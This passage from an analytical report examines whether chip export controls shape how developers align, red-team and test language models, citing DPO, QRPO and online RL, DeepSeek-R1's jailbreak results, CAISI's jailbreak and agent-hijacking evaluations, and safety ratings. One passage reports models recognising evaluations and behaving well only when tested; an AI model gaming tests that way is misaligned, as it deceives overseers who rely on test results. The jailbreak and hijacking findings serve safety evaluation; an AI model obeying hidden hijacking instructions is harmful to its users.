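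Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would move Kimi K4 to around the middle of 2027. Constantin (2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*) adds that the company has begun copying Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's are now harder to copy. Moonshot is also looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has begun using its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

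These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and companies have reasons to blame US restrictions for a late model. If the accounts are accurate, the two companies first responded to losing both routes by waiting longer and looking for other suppliers, and there is no sign yet that either has changed how it trains its models to refuse requests.

### If both routes narrow

We can only infer what developers do next. The easiest substitute for a closed teacher is an open-weight one, because its owner cannot cut off access. Anyone who downloads it can also read its token probabilities, which makes on-policy distillation possible. But the developer needs chips to run the teacher as well as the student, and a company whose models are already near the frontier would soon run out of useful teachers.

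A developer that could no longer learn from a stronger model's answers would have to do its own exploration, which means more online RL. Better defences against distillation would therefore push Chinese developers towards online methods just as the rental rule makes the necessary chips harder to get. Companies with H20s or a working Ascend system could manage this better than those that relied on rented Nvidia chips, so Moonshot looks more exposed than Z.ai.

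Refusal training should change much less, because it takes little compute and doesn't require a foreign teacher model. The greater risk is indirect, since a company six months late with its next model may be less willing to do any work that delays the release further.

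## Developers in other countries, with and without chip limits

Chinese technical reports show what developers did while chips were hard to buy, but not what they would have done with an unrestricted supply. Developers in other countries offer a rough comparison. If a compute shortage of any cause favours offline preference training, small laboratories in every country should prefer it. If the American chip limits have an additional effect, developers under those limits should use offline methods more than equally small developers elsewhere.

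Developers can be divided into four groups by budget and access to chips. Small developers mostly used offline methods to train their models' conduct, whether or not they could buy chips freely, and by mid-2026 some developers in each group used online RL. Budget therefore seems to affect how developers train conduct, while chip limits have little detectable additional effect.

### Meta's choice of DPO

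Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,000 H100s. Few developers had more chips, but Meta still chose DPO after trying PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a minimum word count.

A critic as large as the main model would have needed about 6,500 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, which is the capacity of 81 H100s. Meta could easily have supplied that many, so a developer's statement that it chose DPO because of compute is weak evidence that it was short of chips.

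Meta trained the model in rounds, mostly on the newest preference data, rather than on a fixed set of old answers. This data came from the best models of earlier rounds, so the pairs resembled what the model would write itself. In the safety experiment by Xu, Fu and colleagues, a similar change removed much of DPO's weakness.

Meta also had to correct a flaw in the DPO loss, which depends only on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. If training halves the preferred answer's probability and cuts the rejected answer's to a tenth of its original value, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62 with β at 0.1, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. Meta added a term that discourages drops in the preferred answer's probability.

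For Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta switched to a short SFT stage, then online RL, then a short DPO stage. It explained that too much SFT and DPO had limited the model's exploration during online RL. Meta had plenty of chips before and after the switch, so chip supply does not explain it.

Other large American developers have used online RL for harmlessness as well as reasoning. Anthropic used it for harmlessness in its 2022 work on constitutional AI, and in December 2024 OpenAI described using SFT and then online RL to teach its o-series models to reason about a written safety policy. Neither company publishes enough about its current models to show how much compute this training takes.

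### Ai2 and the cost of going online

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, can buy the same chips as Meta but has far less money. For *Tulu 3* (2024), it compared PPO and DPO on preference data. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. PPO scored slightly lower, though Ai2 had not tuned it and thought that more compute or tuning might help.

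Ai2 decided that DPO was "more economical" given its limited resources and the difficulty of evaluating reward models. It kept PPO mainly for problems whose answers a program can check. The careful version of the first view predicts this division, which here resulted from a tight budget without any export controls.

A year later Ai2 was spending far more on online RL. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Ai2 pre-trained itself and then put through SFT, DPO and online RL. The RL covered maths, code, instruction following and general chat. The whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

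Post-training took about nine of those days, partly because Ai2 ran each stage several times to find good settings. Testing learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 chips for each run. The final RL runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to unstable training.

After releasing the model, Ai2 continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think. The extension used about 113,000 H100-hours, worth $226,000 and equal to 11% of the chip-hours Ai2 had used on the base model. Ai2 thus used a substantial share of its compute after pre-training, as DeepSeek did under export limits. Most of Ai2's extra compute went to reasoning.

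These figures leave out much of the text generation behind the offline stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, adds about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer with AMD's MI250X chips. Ai2 used this time to generate training data for SFT and DPO, and to discard RL questions that were already too easy for the model. The total is hard to compare with the 56-day run because it covers the whole model family and an MI250X has about two-fifths of the H100's peak arithmetic speed. But generating text was clearly a large part of the work, even for the offline methods.

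Ai2 also did this work on a different make of chip from the one it used for training. So a developer that faces no export limits may still split its work between kinds of chip, much as Chinese companies do, to use whatever it can get.

### Apertus and QRPO

Switzerland's first Apertus models are the clearest example of offline alignment by a developer with many chips. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports the use of up to 4,096 chips to pre-train models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Pre-training the larger model took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. Yet DeepSeek used online RL for V3, while the Swiss team aligned its models with an offline method called quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO).

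QRPO starts from the same equation as DPO but deals differently with Z, the sum over every possible answer. It changes the reward so that Z has a known value, by replacing an answer's score with its rank among the reference model's answers to the same question:

```
q(x, y)  =  share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y

loss  =  ( q(x, y)  −  β log Z  −  β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] )²

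Z  =  β · ( e^(1/β) − 1 )
```

Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores were, so Z has a simple formula. The loss is zero when the model has changed an answer's probability by exactly the right amount for its rank.

For each question, the starting model wrote ten answers, so q is 1 for the best, 0.9 for the second-best and 0.8 for the third. Apertus divided β by the length of the answer, giving an average of about 0.03. At that value, the target is for the best answer to become 33 times as likely as it was under the starting model, the second-best 1.2 times as likely, and the third-best only 4% as likely. Because each answer has its own target, the loss does not reward the model for making a good answer less likely, whereas DPO's loss can.

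*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced QRPO, tested it on chat and on writing code. The developer generates and scores the reference answers beforehand. A few are enough, though more can improve the results. In Apertus's own tests, QRPO and DPO did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter one.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they avoided PPO and GRPO because online methods need careful tuning and a lot of compute. The compute argument is less convincing for this project. With ten answers per question, compared with eight in the earlier GRPO example, QRPO saves little on text generation. Under the same assumptions, GRPO on 100,000 questions would take a 70-billion-parameter model about 1,100 H100-hours, which is negligible compared with pre-training. The Swiss team probably gained more from generating, scoring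 and training in separate steps, which takes fewer engineers.

The Apertus team used QRPO largely to shape the model's conduct, including honesty, safety and refusals. For uncontroversial questions, a ready-made reward model scored the answers. For controversial ones, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rated how well each answer followed a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, one of them on preventing harm. To save compute, the team then had Qwen3-32B compare only the five highest-scoring answers with each other.

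The Swiss Apertus project had not yet used RL on checkable problems, and its model's maths suffered. Ettinger and colleagues measured 36.2% on the MATH test for Apertus 70B and 96.2% for Olmo 3.1 Think, a model less than half the size, though much of that gap may come from Olmo's SFT on long worked solutions. For Apertus 1.5, the next generation, the project moved to DPO with at least some freshly written answers.

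### Other small developers with free access

Online RL is affordable even for developers much smaller than the Swiss project. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes Hebrew models adapted from other companies' open weights. The Israeli team used both DPO and GRPO on rented Nvidia chips. In each GRPO step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 64 questions, and its reward began to level off after 250 steps, or 512,000 answers. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the 24-billion-parameter model's run would have taken about 2,000 H100-hours, or $4,000, even if every answer had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens.

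The French company Mistral trained its Magistral reasoning models in 2025 with a modified version of GRPO. Mistral removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly because it did not think keeping a frozen reference copy was worth the compute. Companies outside China therefore also look for forms of online RL that use less compute.

National projects in Asia used different training methods. South Korea's EXAONE 4.0, from LG, and India's Sarvam-M were both trained with online RL for reasoning in 2025. Japan's PLaMo 2, from Preferred Networks, was trained with SFT and DPO. All three developers could buy Nvidia's leading chips, so differences in export rules do not explain their choices.

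### Russian models

Russia faces stricter limits than China. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia stopped selling there that March.

*T-pro 2.0* (2025) comes closest to what the first view predicts. T-Tech, a Moscow company, adapted Qwen3-32B to Russian and aligned it with DPO "without the overhead of online RL". The paper lists the absence of PPO and GRPO as a limitation that may make the model less robust on unfamiliar tasks. On 32 H100s, SFT took 9 hours and DPO took 28, a total of 1,184 chip-hours worth about $2,400.

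T-Tech generated a lot of text for DPO, even though the method is labelled offline. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 100,000 instructions, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Under the earlier assumptions, GRPO with the same 16 answers would have taken only about 1.3 times as much chip time. A mixed method would also have been feasible. *Ultra-DPO* combines stored pairs with fresh answers, and in its tests this took 49% more chip time than DPO and raised the best win rate from 84.7% to 87.8%. T-Tech therefore probably saved mainly engineering work, because it did not have to run generation and training together.

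T-Tech also started from a model that had already learned to reason through Alibaba's online RL. T-pro scored about the same as Qwen3-32B on a Russian version of a mathematics competition (roughly 70%) and higher on a Russian chat test (91.1 against 84.0). SFT and DPO were enough to improve its conversation while keeping most of its reasoning skill. A developer starting from a base model could not have skipped online RL with so little loss of reasoning skill.

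Export limits did not stop T-Tech, a Moscow company, from using 32 H100s, a chip Nvidia began selling only after it had left the Russian market. T-Tech may have rented the chips abroad or got them through another country. If restricted chips are available in these quantities, the limits barely constrain a job that takes less than two days.

Sber, Russia's largest bank, has moved from offline to online training. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes a 20-billion-parameter model that Sber pre-trained itself and aligned with a modified form of DPO. Sber found that ordinary DPO widened the gap between good and bad answers without making the good ones more accurate, which led to invented facts and unstable training. Sber therefore changed the loss to put more weight on improving the good answers, much as Meta did for Llama 3.

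The version with DPO scored 79.3% on the harmlessness part of a Russian test, compared with 75.9% for the earlier version without it. Its honesty score stayed the same. Alignment took few resources. Sber estimates that training the base model emitted 251 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that including the DPO version raised the total to 255 tonnes, an increase of 1.6%.

For *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, Sber ran a full DPO stage with preference pairs based on answers from the model's preview version. The model has 702 billion parameters, and its entry on the Russian benchmark MERA lists 32 H100s, which ran the benchmark but may not have trained the model. According to Mitchell (2026) in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*, Sber added online RL after DPO for the next version, launched in July 2026. On its page for that model, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber presents online RL as the main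 addition and credits it with better scores for following instructions and in head-to-head comparisons of answers. These are gains in everyday behaviour, so Sber was not using online RL only for reasoning.

Yandex, Russia's largest search company, apparently adopted online RL earlier. According to LLM Reference's third-party catalogue, *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, the company started from another developer's open weights and used online RL for Alice AI, introduced in October 2025. The catalogue is a weaker source than a technical report and does not explain what the RL was for.

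### Gulf models

Gulf developers have needed American licences for leading chips since October 2023, but they have more money than most national projects. In Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute aligned its Falcon-H1 models with SFT and DPO in 2025, then used GRPO for a reasoning version in early 2026. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the company G42 released K2 Think in September 2025. They started from a Qwen2.5 model and trained it to reason with SFT and GRPO.

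Two months after K2 Think was released, the United States authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The university and G42 had already used online RL before the largest supplies were approved. The licences and the wait for them don't seem to have determined the choice of method, but the Gulf cases concern reasoning, so they offer little evidence about harmlessness training.

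### Comparing the four groups

| Budget | Chip access | Training of conduct and preferences | Training of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Free | DPO in rounds for Llama 3; online RL at OpenAI and Anthropic | Online RL |
| Large | Restricted | Online RL for Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly online RL from 2025 |
| Small | Free | DPO for Tülu 3; QRPO for Apertus; DPO and some online RL for Olmo 3 | Online RL for Olmo 3, Magistral and Dicta-LM; none for the first Apertus |
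| Small | Restricted | DPO for T-pro and early GigaChat; online RL added for GigaChat 3.5 | Online RL for K2 Think; T-pro inherited it from Qwen3 |

Developers with small budgets tended to train their models' conduct offline. Tülu 3, Apertus, T-pro and the early GigaChat models were all trained this way, in three countries with very different access to chips. Budget was not the only factor, since Meta made the same choice for Llama 3 despite having far more money. Budget is also a poor predictor of how developers trained reasoning, because small developers in several countries were using online RL for it by 2025.

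Among developers with similar budgets, chip restrictions have no clear effect. The reports on Llama 3, Tülu 3, Apertus and T-pro all give compute as a reason for preferring an offline method, and only T-pro comes from a restricted country. Among large developers, Alibaba used online RL to make Qwen2.5 harmless in 2024, while Meta, which had far better access to chips, used DPO, an offline method, for Llama 3 that year. This is the opposite of what we would expect if chip limits pushed developers toward offline methods.

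Chip restrictions might still cause delay. Sber made online RL a headline feature about 20 months after Ai2 described using it for Tülu 3. But the first Apertus models were also trained without online RL, and Sber, a bank entering the field, may have needed time to build the software.

The cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. The small, restricted group contains about five developers, and only T-Tech reports its chips, training time and reason for avoiding online RL. If restriction raised the chance of choosing an offline method from 50% to 75%, a group this size could easily fail to show the difference.

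The groups differ in more than budget and access. Some developers pre-trained their own models, while others built on models that someone else had already trained with RL. Their models' release dates also differ, which matters because online RL spread quickly after 2024. Budget itself is hard to define. The Swiss project counts as small beside Meta, but it had more compute for pre-training than DeepSeek used for V3, and Sber's newest models are larger than most in its group.

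T-Tech's next model could test the effect of scarce compute better than another comparison between countries. The company has said it plans to address T-pro's limitations, including the lack of online RL. If it adds online RL while the American rules on Russia stay the same, engineering time was probably the main obstacle. If it still uses only offline methods and again cites compute, the case that scarcity affected its choice would be stronger, though it would still be unclear whether the company lacked money or access to chips.

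## Whether chip shortages cut red-teaming and safety testing

A developer short of chips could train its models as thoroughly as its rivals and save compute by testing them less. Outsiders might not notice, because developers usually publish far more about training than about safety tests. But a company that pre-trains its own models would save little compute by cutting tests. Automated red-teaming of a chatbot costs a few thousand dollars, and the most expensive tests need experts and laboratories more than chips. Leading Chinese developers do publish much less safety testing than leading American ones, but so do some companies with plenty of chips.

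### What an automated campaign costs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful requests and tries each one with 30 known jailbreaks. Because a model may refuse once and comply the next time, the developer runs every combination five times, for a total of 150,000 attempts. Each prompt is 1,000 tokens long and each answer 2,000, and a second model reads both and writes a 500-token judgement. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices as $1.74 per million tokens read and $3.48 per million written. If both models are charged at those prices, the whole test costs about $2,350.

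| Step | Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the prompt | 1,000 | 150 million | $261 |
| Model writes an answer | 2,000 | 300 million | $1,044 |
| Judge reads both | 3,000 | 450 million | $783 |
| Judge writes its judgement | 500 | 75 million | $261 |
| Total | 6,500 | 975 million | $2,349 |

Running the safety-testing campaign once would cost about $2,340, which is 0.8% of the $294,000 DeepSeek reported for training R1 and R1-Zero and 0.04% of the $5.6 million it reported for V3. Repeating it on 50 versions of a model during training would cost about $117,000, or 2% of V3's reported cost.

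Testing takes a larger share of compute for a small developer that adapts somebody else's model. With the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and a judge of the same size, the campaign would take about 61 H100-hours, compared with 157 for the GRPO run in that example and 11 for the DPO run. A developer that chose DPO could therefore use more than five times as much compute on testing as on training, and would have a reason to cut back on testing.

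The kind of chip matters less for red-teaming than for training. H20s and unconnected machines are well suited to red-teaming, and Yu's use of an Ascend server shows that some Chinese chips can at least run the judge model.

Tests of agents need far more tokens. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute gave Moonshot AI's model up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts on a simulated company network. At the prices of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the ten attempts would cost at most $3,480. A set of 100 such scenarios could cost up to $348,000, more than DeepSeek reported for training R1 and R1-Zero together. The actual cost would probably be much lower, because an agent mostly rereads its own history, and DeepSeek charges only $0.0145 per million tokens for text it has already stored. If nine-tenths of the tokens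 were stored text and the model wrote the rest, the 100 scenarios would cost about $36,000.

Tests that need little compute may also be getting less informative. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass any number of simple tests. Developers would then need longer and more realistic scenarios, which take more compute and more human work to build. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to limit agent tests than chatbot tests.

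### Experts, laboratories and time

People account for much of the cost of testing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get Claude Opus 4.7 to help with known weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). If each expert worked 40 hours at $150 an hour, their time would cost $66,000, or 28 times as much as the automated campaign. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers on laboratory work with those of 19 scientists with doctorates on one test and 12 on another.

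Uplift trials take even more human time. They compare what participants can do with help from an AI model with what others can do using ordinary resources. A laboratory trial in which 100 participants each spent 40 hours would take 4,000 hours, not counting supervision or preparation.

The institute's reviewers found that none of the nine companies they assessed had run an uplift trial on its current flagship model, although Google DeepMind's assessment drew on preliminary results from an outside laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already criticised Anthropic for not running one. Six of the nine companies were American or European, so companies skip this kind of test even when they can buy all the chips they want.

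Testing also takes time, and a developer trying to catch up with its competitors may mind the delay more than the cost. Two companies told the institute that they had given outside evaluators more than two weeks of continuous access before release. Z.ai reported a safety team of "10+" technical staff working on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. A team of that size can run many automated campaigns but would struggle to organise laboratory studies too.

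### DeepSeek-R1's safety report

DeepSeek published its most detailed safety tests in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its staff wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 risks, including discrimination, violence, cybercrime and academic dishonesty, then translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labeled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and on a sample its labels matched those of human reviewers more than 95% of the time. For a second test, DeepSeek combined questions from this set with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

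| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions (%) | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with external filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share a base model, but jailbreaks worked on R1 more than twice as often as on V3. The difference must come from what DeepSeek did after pre-training. R1 had far more reasoning training than V3 and only a short stage of harmlessness training, but the test does not show which of these made it easier to jailbreak. A chip shortage probably wasn't the cause, because the harmlessness training took so little compute that DeepSeek could easily have done more.

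DeepSeek dealt with the problem on its own service by adding a filter that compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends only the matching conversations to V3. V3 checks them against eleven written standards and decides whether to withdraw the answer. DeepSeek chose V3 for the review to balance effectiveness and efficiency.

The filter makes the service much safer but less useful. With it, R1 refused 87.3% of the jailbreak questions and 27.3% of the direct ones, compared with 5.6% of the direct ones without it. The filter protects only DeepSeek's own customers. Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter, and that version gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak questions. DeepSeek advises companies that use the downloaded model to build a similar filter.

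DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages, producing a set of 9,330 questions. Safe answers scored five points, refusals four and unsafe answers none. R1 reached 74.2% of the possible points without the filter and 85.9% with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 88.3%. On six public safety tests, R1 averaged 85.9% without the filter and 95.0% with it. Its weakest result was 35.0% on HarmBench, which DeepSeek attributed largely to questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics.

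Running all the in-house questions takes about 12,000 answers per model, which would cost about $190 at the prices in the campaign example. Writing 560 questions by hand and checking the translations probably cost more. The report covers many of the same risks as China's registration tests, but it does not test whether R1 could help an expert make a weapon, whether it would deceive its developers or how it behaves as an agent. Questions about weapons and deception would have added little chip time, so a shortage does not easily explain DeepSeek's choice of risks.

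### Independent ratings

Chinese developers have disclosed little about their models' dangerous abilities since then. The Future of Life Institute looked for tests of biological and chemical risks in the reports on each company's flagship model and found none for DeepSeek-V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai told the institute that it had released the same version of GLM-5 that it evaluated, but gave no details of the evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described their tests at length.

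Seven outside experts graded the companies on their public record and their answers to a survey. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Under American chip limits | Risk assessment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | No | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | No | C+ | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | F | 0.87 |
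| xAI | No | D− | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 |

The three Chinese companies all failed on risk assessment, as would be expected if chip shortages cut testing. But Mistral, which can buy Nvidia chips, also failed and came last overall. xAI did only slightly better than these four on risk assessment and scored below Z.ai and Alibaba overall.

The ranking also changes quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth in the previous edition, followed by Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Seven months later, Meta had risen to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework and more tests, and xAI had fallen to seventh. Neither company had ever been under chip limits, so chip supply does not explain either change.

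Chinese companies may have run tests despite their failing grades for risk assessment, because the grades measure disclosure as much as safety. A company that tests privately gets little credit, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the 2026 survey. Chinese developers also submit their assessments to the regulator in private.

### The American government's tests

CAISI has run its own tests on several Chinese models, which avoids the problem of unpublished results. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first results, saying they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's parent department thus has an interest in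 Chinese models looking unsafe. But CAISI has also published findings in their favour, including that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

| Models | Published | What CAISI tested | Main finding on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, jailbreaks, hijacking, censorship | Much weaker than American models |
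| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, censorship | No safeguard tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost | No safeguard tests |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, jailbreaks, hijacking | Mixed, but better than other Chinese models |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | July 2026 | Cyber ability | Safeguards did not stop offensive work |

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives compliance rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5% to 12% for the American ones on requests for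 help with things like phishing and malware.

CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 followed the hidden instructions 12 times as often as agents built on the leading American models.

The next two evaluations are less useful here. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, but this measures censorship rather than whether the model helps with crimes. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found that the model was about eight months behind leading American models in ability, but did not test its safeguards.

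CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's safety depended on the task. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American models. It never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved exploiting software flaws.

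For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot in the same way. All three companies work under the same American rules, so something else must explain why GLM-5.2 did better. Z.ai may have trained it harder on such attacks, or had better data.

The contrast between GLM-5.2's refusals in conversation and its conduct as an agent is more consistent with a chip shortage, because safety training for agents needs long rollouts, which use a lot of compute. But China's registration tests, which do not cover agents, could also explain the contrast, as could demand for models that help with security work. Kimi K3 also attempted offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation that included British testers, so the finding does not rest on an American agency alone.

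CAISI compared safeguards under unequal conditions in its GLM-5.2 evaluation. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, but tested the American models through cloud services with their developers' filters on. Filters can greatly change the results. DeepSeek found that its filter cut R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

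The method suits a business that plans to download a model, because the download would come without the filters, but it is a poor measure of how well the developer trained the model. CAISI switched off the American models' filters for its tests of ability, and doing the same for the safeguard tests would allow a fairer comparison of training. Filters may not explain the whole gap in 2025, since the American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

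The question sets are also small. With 30 cyber requests, one answer changes the result by more than three percentage points. CAISI keeps its questions private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents outsiders from checking them.

### Customers and flagship models first

A company with other uses for every chip could cut safety tests even if they need little compute. Chinese developers have described this kind of pressure on their compute. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team said that American companies might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power and put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that meeting delivery requirements took up most of Alibaba's compute. Business Today (2026) quotes Lin as saying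 "we are stretched thin" and reports similar views at Tencent and Zhipu AI (renamed Z.ai). The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that speakers at the conference also named American export controls as an obstacle.

Lin was talking about research in general, not safety, and the argument applies better to some safety work than to others. A Chinese company has to test a public chatbot before it can register the service, so basic testing is part of delivering the product. Research on how future models might deceive their developers has no deadline and no customer, so it would be easier to postpone.

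RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, gives another reason to expect an effect. They accept that scarcity may encourage efficient methods but argue that it also limits experiments. Developers try many approaches and discard most of them, so a company with more chips can learn sooner what works. They cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who described the embargo on advanced chips as the company's main constraint. Lin and Heim were arguing for tighter chip controls, but their reasoning also applies to safety work. A team that can try twenty versions of its refusal training will probably find a better one than a team that can try two, even if each version takes little compute.

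MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) combined these figures with estimates of the cost of training the companies' released models, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share used for final training runs | Remainder |
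|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If scarcity forced companies to put nearly everything into their flagship models, Z.ai and MiniMax should have spent a much larger share on final runs than OpenAI did. Z.ai's share was only slightly larger. MiniMax's was more than twice OpenAI's, but Denain and Wu put it at about 12% without the company's video models. They warn against firm conclusions because the analysis covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, also notes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though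 they can copy ideas from companies ahead of them.

The absolute difference is much larger. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, so the Chinese companies could run far fewer experiments of every kind. They could still easily afford automated red-teaming. Running the $2,350 campaign every day for a year would cost about $860,000, or 0.4% of Z.ai's research compute spending and 0.6% of MiniMax's.

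Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the remainder went to safety. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs. It gives no separate figure for safety, so a company could halve its safety research without the cut showing in this breakdown.

### Companies with plenty of chips

If chip shortages limit safety testing, companies with more chips should do more of it. The three companies rated highest for safety have very large supplies. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic, which scored highest, almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025.

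xAI is the clearest exception. Epoch AI ranks it among the five developers with the most compute in late 2025, and its parent company, SpaceX, has since had enough capacity to rent some to Anthropic and Google. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also found that xAI had no procedure connecting the results of dangerous-ability tests to decisions about release, which would take no chips at all.

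Abundant compute does not guarantee that tests happen in time, either. OpenAI told the institute that outside evaluators finished their safety tests of its model only after many of its own teams had started using it. To change that order, OpenAI would have had to make its staff wait, because more chips would not have helped.

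## Whether chip shortages hold back interpretability

Tests of a model's answers become less reliable once the model can recognise a test, as Chinese and American models increasingly do. Interpretability lets researchers study a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Most of this work takes little compute. Alibaba has published interpretability tools for models about as large as those Google has covered. Google and Anthropic have plenty of chips, but both have moved away from the most ambitious interpretability research. A chip shortage probably matters most to universities that want to study the largest models.

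### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Few of them mean anything alone, because the model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers and so uses overlapping combinations of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to separate these combinations into features.

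Once the researcher has recorded the activations from one layer, the SAE learns to rebuild each of them from a few features. In a common version:

```
z  =  TopK( ReLU( E·h + b ) )
ĥ  =  D·z + c
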